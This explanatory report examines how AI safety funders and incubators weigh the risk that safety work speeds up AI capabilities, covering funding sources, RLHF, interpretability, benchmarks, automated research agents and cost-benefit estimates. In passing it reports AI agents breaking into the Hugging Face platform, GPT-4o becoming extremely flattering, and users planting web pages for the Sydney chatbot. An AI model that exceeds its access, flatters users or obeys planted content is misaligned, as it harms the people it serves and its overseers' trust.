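# How AI safety funders and incubators weigh the risk of speeding up AI capabilities

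## What safety funders and incubators decide, and why capabilities matter

AI safety funders are the foundations, funds, companies and public agencies that pay for work meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Incubators pursue the same aim at an earlier stage by selecting founders, matching them and helping them start organisations. Both face the problem that a project meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful sooner.

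Suppose an applicant asks for money to build a test of how well AI agents do real work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software much as a person would.) The test would contain a few hundred paid office tasks, such as reconciling accounts or repairing a program, with a way to score each result. Regulators could use the scores to see how much work AI can already take over, but developers could also use them to train their next agents to score higher. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, invited proposals for tests of this kind in 2023. Funding such a test probably supports both uses, but rejecting it may leave regulators without the information they need.

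### Five terms

An AI system's *capabilities* are its general abilities, such as reasoning, coding and planning, whether or not the system is safe. A model that starts solving physics problems it used to get wrong has become more capable.

A *capability externality* is an increase in general capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of a team making a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which also makes it more capable.

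*Dual-use research* produces results that can be used for both protection and harm. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example in which the skills that let a model find and patch a security hole also help an attacker who finds the hole before it is patched. For a safety funder, the two uses are usually improving safety and speeding up capabilities.

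Work makes *differential progress* when it advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika show that anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike anything a model saw in training) tends to improve as image models get more accurate, but that some methods improve it without raising accuracy.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, grantmaker Catherine Brewer gives the example of two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other offers and would probably not have started their organisation without quick seed money. The idea also applies to harm. If an AI company would have built the same office-work test a month later anyway, the grant gave developers a month's head start and regulators a month's extra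 warning, and neither matters much.

### Who holds the money in late 2026

Donors spent around $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Most of its own money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes a programme covering technical safety research, governance and policy, training for people who want to enter the field, and projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon.

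Coefficient Giving awards some of this money through open calls, such as its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. It also increasingly acts like an incubator. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is looking for founders rather than finished proposals, and *Open Thread 451* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives the terms. Dedicated incubators such as Catalyze do comparable work with far less money to hand out.

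Several other private funders work alongside Coefficient. Longview Philanthropy advises major donors, and Macroscopic Ventures makes investments as well as grants. Macroscopic also joined the Astralis Foundation's call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for work on countries other than the US and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* associates the Survival and Flourishing Fund with the billionaire investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund brings in outsiders such as Alexander to evaluate applications for a single round.

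Manifund is a regranting platform where donors provide the money and individuals with their own budgets choose where it goes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* announced Manifund's newest fund in 2026, which is for animal welfare, with a particular focus on its overlap with AI. Another platform, grantmaking.ai, lets anyone publish a review of a project seeking funding. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced its first $1 million round. Governments also make grants. In Britain, the AI Security Institute and ARIA, an agency for speculative research, employ people who choose AI safety projects.

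The sums that safety funders and incubators offer vary by a factor of several thousand. At the small end, the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, and its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

| Funder or call | Size of a single grant | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Project Tailwind | up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation | Astral Codex Ten |
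| Coefficient's technical safety call, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | Coefficient Giving |
| Middle powers call | mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Astralis Foundation |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically below $150,000 | EA Funds |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Thinking Machines | up to $50,000, in credits for its own service | Thinking Machines |

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

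The Long-Term Future Fund mattered more than its budget suggests because many of its grants were the first money that a person or project received. By EA Funds' count, it made over 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the outgoing managers' reasons for closing the fund. Other funders now make many grants, so the fund was less needed, and the managers thought their other work was more valuable. The unusual grants they liked best, to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, created legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. They also worried that full-time grantmakers rarely form deep views of their own about a field because they spend little time on technical work or running organisations. The fund had relied on people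 who did such work themselves and made grants part-time.

That last point matters for capability externalities, because experience training models helps people guess whether a training method will end up in commercial ones. The Transformative AI Fund has taken the opposite approach, with a full-time team and the former lead of the old fund as adviser.

About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and similar projects. Much of it passes through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools several funders' money and uses the S-process, an algorithm for combining evaluators' rankings. The platform expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The other roughly $0.9 million is seed money for the Transformative AI Fund, which promises to be early, fast and tolerant of failure. It invites applications for projects nobody thought to request. Its launch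 announcement excludes biosecurity and nuclear projects with no link to AI but has no rule on capability gains, so for now whoever reads an application has to judge them.

### Money from the AI companies

The new fund is moving quickly because of a forecast. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This projection came from a model and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the range at $37 billion to $100 billion. Both estimates cover giving to all causes, including malaria and animal welfare, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety.

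Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. The company matches employees' share donations, but many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

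This money ties safety work to the fortunes of the companies it is supposed to check. Stan points to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of questions for a strategy meeting, how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. One commenter on the draft would have guessed that the chance was above 10%.

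The same exposure gives a funder a financial reason to worry less about faster capabilities, whatever its staff intend. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, but if the nonprofit spends on the same causes, the giving budget would still rise and fall with the price of AI shares.

### Where a project can meet the question

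A funder can consider capabilities at several points before and after it pays, starting when it decides what a call for proposals will cover. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call listed 21 research areas. It marked some topics as favourites and set a high bar for others, such as new designs for more transparent language models. The office-work test would not have fitted any of the 21 areas well. The call directed people with other ideas elsewhere, including to a separate call on capability evaluations. Astralis publishes a list of what it will not fund.

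But a call's scope only filters projects that come through the call, and a growing share do not. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026), a managing director at Coefficient, described a shift towards finding a gap, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the founder start. Coefficient paused its call on AI governance partly to free staff for this work. A grantmaker who thought of a project and persuaded someone to run it is probably not the best person to judge whether it should exist.

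Applicants to Coefficient's 2025 call first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which left little room to discuss side effects. Those who got further sent a research plan, timeline and budget, and for a small grant one short video call usually completed the process. Jake Mendel of Coefficient's technical team wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time getting better proposals, partly by steering applicants towards different ones. For the office-work test, the application stage is the easiest time to suggest keeping the tasks private.

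Grantmakers next consult former colleagues and neutral specialists, because applicants have reason to oversell their projects. 80,000 Hours notes that AI safety grantmaking is less quantitative than other philanthropy of its kind and relies on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the record of similar grants. The investigator then writes a recommendation for senior staff, who usually know the subject less well.

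The funder may attach conditions, such as paying for only part of the work or holding back the second half of the money until the grantee reaches certain milestones. By renewal, the test is public and the funder can see whether developers use it as a training target. lukeprog says that Coefficient takes a special interest in scaling up its best performers, and a test that everyone uses would look like one of them.

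Very few people are available to do all these checks. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), former Coefficient grantmaker Julian Hazell guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, an estimate he spent 20 minutes on and had little confidence in. If they had $1 billion a year to spend, each would handle between $17 million and $33 million. Reviews at Coefficient regularly take months, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, and Hazell wrote in June 2026 that, as far as he could tell, funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. A check for capability externalities is easy to drop because the applicant will not complain.

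### Whether a small grant can speed anything up

The case against speeding up AI is mostly that it leaves auditors, regulators and safety researchers less time to prepare before AI reaches a dangerous level. lukeprog argues that very little of the commercial, government and nonprofit infrastructure needed for transformative AI exists yet. Timing also matters in engineering. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development.

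This argument assumes that the extra time would be used for preparation, which is not guaranteed. Better AI might also help with that preparation. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that a more intelligent model could avoid some failures, and they consider the overall effect of capabilities on safety mixed. They still want safety researchers to leave capability work to others, because so many people already do it.

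Concern about the speed of AI development has spread well beyond funders. On 28 July 2026, about 1,300 employees of US AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow automated AI development. That count comes from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review article hostile to the campaign. In September, Astral Codex Ten reported that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also agreed to "pace the frontier."

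Sceptics can doubt that a $50,000 grant speeds up capabilities at all, even if they agree that acceleration is bad. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out about one forty-thousandth of Anthropic's valuation at listing over the fund's entire lifetime. The comparison is rough because a valuation is not a research budget, but no plausible correction would make the two sums similar. If companies are already racing to build office agents, one more test may change very little.

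Funders justify small grants by pointing to large effects, which is a problem for the sceptics. Berger's favourite example is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first full cohort had five fellows. The programme reports that cohorts now number around 100 and that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies. Berger chose a success, but EA Funds expects the same pattern across its portfolio, with most grants achieving little and an occasional one achieving enough to make up for the rest. Harms probably follow that pattern too. A test is easy to copy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika credit good benchmarks with drawing large research communities to a problem, so the office-work test is a fair candidate for a small grant with a big side effect.

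The effects of larger grants are also hard to prove. A commenter under lukeprog's post wrote that Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That judgment depends on how OpenAI would have fared without the money, which the commenter doesn't estimate.

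## How safety research can speed up AI capabilities

Safety researchers rarely aim to build a stronger model, but their work can help developers who do. A developer may use the researchers' training methods, findings, tests or software, or hire people they trained. Safety work can also speed up AI without anyone copying it, by fixing a fault that kept a product off the market. One training method has a detailed public history, but several of the other routes are supported mostly by argument.

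### RLHF, a safety technique that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word on web pages. That is a different goal from following instructions, so a raw model may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tackled this problem in OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

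1. Hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

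The team called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text.

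Whether this was a capability gain depends on the measure. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing some of the original next-word training back in. The small model had probably not learned to solve problems that the large one could not. But customers could get much more use out of the abilities it already had, which matters a great deal to a company that sells access to models.

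Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) as a first step towards methods for supervising AI systems whose actions people cannot easily judge. At the time, many researchers thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. By Christiano's account, his team refined the method until it looked ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

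Christiano gave several reasons to think that the harm from speeding up capabilities through RLHF research was small. He argued that training models only to imitate good examples works nearly as well as full RLHF, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that if safety researchers had held it back, companies would have underestimated their models for longer and then caught up more abruptly. In a footnote added later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

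Oliver Habryka disputed this in the comments under Christiano's post, arguing that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

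Much of the gap between Habryka and Christiano came from what each counted as AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano guessed that AI progress would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF alone sped up AI progress by at least four to eight weeks. Another commenter thought Habryka's investment total was too high, since a company investing $50 billion a year would have to hire about 55,000 people. If the total were smaller, the same $10 billion would be a larger percentage increase.

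They never settled whether imitation alone would have produced a product that people wanted. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one tuned on examples and one with RLHF, which suggested a real but modest difference. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly with users that he called it "economically unviable". An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Sydney is an example of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF. But the guess may be wrong, and Sydney also searched the web, which users tried to exploit by planting pages for it to find. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of RLHF either, because InstructGPT was trained with both examples and RLHF, while GPT-3 had neither.

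RLHF probably helped make chatbots sellable, and speeding up AI by even a few days is a large effect for a handful of researchers. Christiano accepted that it would be wrong to dismiss the acceleration. The criticism he found most compelling was that safety researchers could have worked on something else until others developed RLHF. He had expected experiments with debate and similar methods to work on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100.

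### Insight into how models work

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A team at Anthropic found small mechanisms called induction heads in transformers, the standard design for language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The team argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

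In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used that finding to improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every word with every other word, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models process text in order and carry a running summary, which takes much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language.

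To find out why, Fu and colleagues based a small test on the induction head. The model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears twice, and at the second marker it has to recall the symbol that followed the first. Existing state space models failed, apparently because they could not store a symbol after a particular event or compare symbols across the string. Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and it also did better on ordinary text. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the marker test and the perplexity of larger models on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

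| Design | Marker test (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer. The older gated design did almost as well with the same two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's lead did not depend on H3. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster algorithm for running such models on graphics chips, which was hardware engineering. The safety researchers contributed a diagnosis and a quick way to check whether a new design had fixed the problem.

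*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, noted that the paper on a later design called Hyena also credited research on induction heads. The post's writer doubted that either design would bring powerful AI much closer. One commenter replied that earlier capabilities papers had credited interpretability too, but as far as they knew, none of those ideas had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Ideas of this kind often stop helping once models get larger. Another commenter answered that interpretability had produced almost no new safety methods either. On this view, a general discovery about transformers will mostly help capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier.

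The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts reached a similar conclusion, though he counts capability gains in interpretability's favor. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists H3 as one of the field's successes. Potts also credits careful study of transformers with better ways of tracking word positions, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. That was a much bigger advance than H3, but he counts it as interpretability only in a broad sense, and the researchers behind it were trying to improve the models. He reports no comparable success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, the company found and fixed the problem without any known help from interpretability. Potts advises the field to win more support by improving models and by diversifying away from safety, so a safety funder whose grantees followed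 his advice would be deliberately funding capabilities work.

One response is to keep some findings private. H3 helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, which concludes that no general rule fits research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. A commenter on that post doubted that interpretability was risky enough to deserve special caution. Another researcher, commenting on the H3 case, thought that barriers to sharing would seriously damage a young academic field. H3 is weak evidence for secrecy, but it gives a funder more reason to look closely at work on how all transformers learn than at a study of why one model lies.

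### Tests that become training targets

Developers can use a test to check whether a change to their model helped. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable, and this applies to capabilities as much as to safety. Fu and colleagues' marker test did this on a small scale by giving the designers of H3 a target.

AI agents can now pursue such a target with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents three to five benchmarks for each of ten faults, such as deception or giving in to a user's false belief. The agents' job was to find training methods that raised a small model's scores. On each benchmark, their progress was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

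(new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that starts at 60% and reaches 80% has covered half the distance to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The agents' scores rose for all ten faults.

The agents did this without seeing any test questions. They knew each benchmark's name and their model's starting score, they could read the research literature, and a separate program scored every model they submitted. Keeping the office-work test's tasks secret is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because developers who can have their models scored as often as they like can still train towards a better result. Limiting the number of attempts might protect the test better than secrecy alone.

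Better tests are also more useful to developers as training targets. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same fault, but it did when agents had to improve on several at once. Training a model on a narrow test of office work would probably improve little beyond its score on that test. Regulators would learn more from a broad, realistic test, but developers would also gain more from training on it.

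This experiment shows that agents can use benchmarks as targets, but it does not measure how much one more benchmark would speed up a large AI company. The effect is probably largest where no good measure exists yet, and those are also the gaps funders most want to fill.

### Tools that automate research

Chen and colleagues' safety research also produced agents that others can reuse. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. It then posted the result to a forum where the other agents could build on it.

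For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience had up to eight hours each to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them would reach that point for roughly $130, not counting the training chips. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost up to $1,200 for one idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

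The same system could probably do capabilities research, since little in its design is specific to safety. Chen and colleagues tested it only on safety faults, but the code is public, and a developer could replace the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks and keep the rest. In trial runs, the shared forum and the literature survey seemed to help most, and both would be as useful for any other topic. The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so a user with no expertise in the subject might get similar results.

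In the experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This stops an agent from making a model safe by making it useless, but a method that raised those scores would pass this check.

Chen and colleagues also ran a trial closer to what an AI company would want. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this holds in wider tests, a company could do part of its safety training faster and with less staff time.

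Such tools may help safety research less than capabilities research. Some dangerous faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and automated researchers cannot run hundreds of experiments that long. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that parts of safety research are hard for anyone to check. Automated researchers could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Capabilities researchers usually notice errors sooner, because a bad method fails to raise the model's score.

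The added effect of a grant for such a tool depends on who does not already have one. Two of the three researchers behind this system were working at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so Anthropic did not need a safety funder to get it. The public release matters more to smaller developers and outside safety groups than to Anthropic. An incubator that builds a new organisation around research agents would also have to consider whether the organisation's likely users already have them.

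### People who join AI companies

Training programmes and small grants turn promising people into skilled researchers, whom AI companies can then hire. Skills learned in safety research are easily applied to capabilities work. OpenAI's early RLHF team, for example, had to build a lot of software for training and scaling language models while colleagues were working on GPT-2. Paul Christiano thinks the strongest criticism of safety-minded people's work at OpenAI is that they helped train language models at all, which he thinks matters more than RLHF.

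It is less clear whether safety grants push people towards AI companies or keep them away. In 2023, one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund suspected that a shortage of grants was sending more researchers to Anthropic. The manager knew of people applying to capability teams there because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety work. Few other such jobs were available, and a grant would have kept some of these people independent.

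A second manager agreed that this was true while the fund was short of money. With a bigger budget, though, it would also pay for talented beginners to build their skills, and more of those people might end up advancing capabilities. Safety funders have far more money in 2026 than the fund had then, so grants to such beginners have probably become more common.

The high share of MATS alumni who work in AI safety only partly addresses this concern. OpenAI's safety researchers developed RLHF as safety work, so a job title does not show whether someone's results will end up in a product. The managers' anecdotes also do not show how many people would have joined an AI company without a grant. To find out, a funder could compare the careers of the people it supported with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.

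### Safer products reach the market sooner

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch warns researchers against looking for a technical field that is sure to help humanity. He argues that no field meets that standard, including technical AI safety.

His reasoning about reliability shows why. Suppose a company holds a product back until it fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, and safety researchers find a way to reach that level a year sooner. The company then releases the product a year earlier with the same failure rate, so its users are no safer, but it has an extra year of revenue to spend on the next model. The research has sped up capabilities without making the model more intelligent.

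In *Some AI research areas*, Critch scored research areas by how much they help to prevent human extinction, in a table he called entirely subjective. He gave 1 out of 10 to robustness in unfamiliar conditions and to preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, and 4 to research on limiting an AI system's side effects. He also expected preference learning to go from fairly neglected in 2015 to not neglected at all by 2030, so a safety funder would add little by paying for it. He thought robustness work did little direct good, but he did not warn researchers against it on the grounds that it brings powerful AI closer.

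*AI Research Considerations* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists possible harmful side effects for every research direction it discusses. For example, *Summary of AI Research Considerations* notes that solving alignment between a single AI system and a single person could speed up the deployment of powerful systems. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger describes a "ditch of danger", in which partial success at alignment can lead to a riskier deployment than failure would. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what anyone wants. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before anyone has good reason to trust it.

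Sydney fits this account if Habryka is right. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things, which RLHF made much easier. Christiano blamed the weakness of the underlying models. If he is right, stopping the chatbots from saying controversial things would not have made them sell.

Critch's argument depends on companies keeping the same standard of reliability. If customers or regulators demand more once better methods exist, some of the improvement will make products safer. Earlier release may also have benefits. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, where researchers can observe the serious failures. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to making taxes more painful so that the public will oppose new ones. For funders, Critch's argument applies most to work that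 fixes faults customers already complain about, because companies have their own reasons to fund it.

### Side effects or deliberate work on capabilities

In 2023, a prospective donor told the Long-Term Future Fund's managers that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't suspected that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. Several managers replied publicly, and two of the replies differed on what had gone wrong.

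One came from a manager who also worked at ARC Evals, an organisation that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The manager did not deny that people in the AI safety community had advanced capabilities, but thought the overwhelming majority of those advances came from people who were trying to make them. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-3 because it wanted a more capable model. The manager allowed one exception, the few people who had started applied RLHF work and so helped to make language models commercially viable. The manager expected other accidental gains to be small, because researchers make far more progress towards a goal when they aim at it.

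Linch Zhang, another manager, thought the community had very likely helped cause some of the decade's worst capability externalities. His main examples also came from outside technical research. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were worried about AI safety, founded DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, introduced them to their first funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Among technical work, Zhang considered RLHF the strongest candidate for a harmful side effect, but he said people were confused about whether its overall effect was good or bad. He had a similar worry about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model with feedback from an AI guided by written principles.

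These accounts conflict less than they seem. DeepMind's founders were deliberately building more capable AI, which fits the first manager's claim. Zhang adds that the community's ideas and contacts helped them do it. Christiano's view also fits the manager's claim, since he thinks helping to train language models did more harm than RLHF.

The first manager's claim covers only advances by people working in the name of AI safety, so it misses outsiders who use safety findings. Fu and colleagues were academics trying to build a better language model, so their work on H3 would not be counted, even though Anthropic's interpretability research guided it. Including H3 would change little because its effect was small, but the claim would miss a larger case of the same kind too. The claim also predates agents that can run hundreds of experiments on their own. And Zhang admitted that the fund had not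 tracked its harmful grants well enough to name the ten worst.

If the first manager is right, a funder should mainly ask what applicants are trying to build. It should reject projects presented as safety work that aim to build stronger models, and worry less about accidental capability gains from other projects. Applied work that makes models easier to sell would still need closer review. A single review at the start would probably not have been enough for RLHF. In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit research lab with no commercial products. By the time its team completed a first RLHF project on language models in 2019, OpenAI had set up a for-profit company and taken investment from Microsoft. A funder would therefore need to check at each renewal who might sell the results.

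If Zhang is right, funders who only read research proposals will miss some of the largest harms, because introductions to investors never appear in proposals. Funders would also need to ask what organisation an applicant might found or join, who would fund it later, and whether it would still put safety first once it had competitors. These questions matter most for incubators, which routinely introduce founders to each other and to investors.

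## Estimating whether a project does more good than harm

Most safety projects that speed up capabilities also do some good, so a funder has to weigh one effect against the other. A simple model for a single project is:

net value = (value of added safety × counterfactual share) − (cost of acceleration × counterfactual share)

The two counterfactual shares need separate estimates because a grant can matter more for one effect than for the other. Suppose a grantmaker values the office-work test's safety gain at 10 points and the harm from acceleration at 20. Regulators have no comparable test, so 80% of the safety gain depends on the grant. AI companies are already building their own tests, so only 30% of the acceleration does. The net value is 8 − 6 = +2. If half of the acceleration depended on the grant, the net value would be 8 − 10 = −2, and the grantmaker should turn the project down.

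Grantmakers rarely write down estimates of a project's benefits and harms. In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund's managers made an explicit rough calculation for 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager had made calculations for whole classes of grants, such as independent researchers or websites, and then mostly used rules of thumb. A third compared each application with an imaginary grant that was only just worth making. If the proposed project cost three times as much as the imaginary grant, the manager asked whether three of those grants would do more good.

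### Why each term is hard to estimate

Funders should ideally value added safety by how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. The choice of scale also matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. On the simple assumption that a permanent catastrophe is equally likely at any time, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. They therefore expect late improvements to stay very valuable. A grantmaker who scored projects in percentage points would give little value to the step from 99.9% to 99.99%, because it adds only 0.09 points.

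The safety value can also be negative, even before counting acceleration. A commenter in the 2023 discussion of the fund's side effects listed several ways a grant for promising alignment research could backfire. The research might lead nowhere and waste the time of others who followed it. The researcher might behave badly enough to put people off the whole topic. A modest safety gain might encourage AI companies to push capabilities further than they otherwise would, or prevent a small accident that would have frightened governments into acting. The commenter still thought funding such research was better than not funding it, because capabilities would almost certainly outpace safety if nobody worked on safety.

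To estimate the harm from acceleration, a grantmaker needs to know how much sooner powerful AI would arrive and how much harm each week of acceleration would do. Even with years of hindsight, Christiano and Habryka disagreed widely about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of RLHF. The harm per week depends on what auditors, regulators and researchers would have done with the extra time. The grantmaker also has to subtract the harm from accidents that more intelligent systems would avoid.

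The counterfactual shares depend on what other people would do, including the applicant. Caleb Parikh, another of the fund's managers, faced this problem when the AI company Conjecture asked for $72,827 to run a two-day safety workshop in Japan. An organisation with flexible money has reason to show funders its most attractive project. If it would have paid for that project anyway, the grant in effect pays for something else, which the funder may like less. Parikh was also concerned about giving Conjecture more influence. Because of both concerns, he treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as he otherwise would have. He did not claim the figure was reliable, and he approved the grant.

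### A worked example

The fund manager who thought accidental capability gains were small guessed that research aimed at a goal is probably about ten times as effective at advancing it as research that only happens to be related to it. On that guess, a year of one safety researcher's work would advance capabilities about as much as a tenth of a year of one capabilities researcher's work.

If the world had 1,000 safety researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, one more safety researcher-year would add 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1%, to the year's safety work. If it also contributed as much to capabilities as 0.1 capabilities researcher-years, it would add 0.1 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0002%, to the year's capabilities work. The percentage gain for safety would be 500 times as large.

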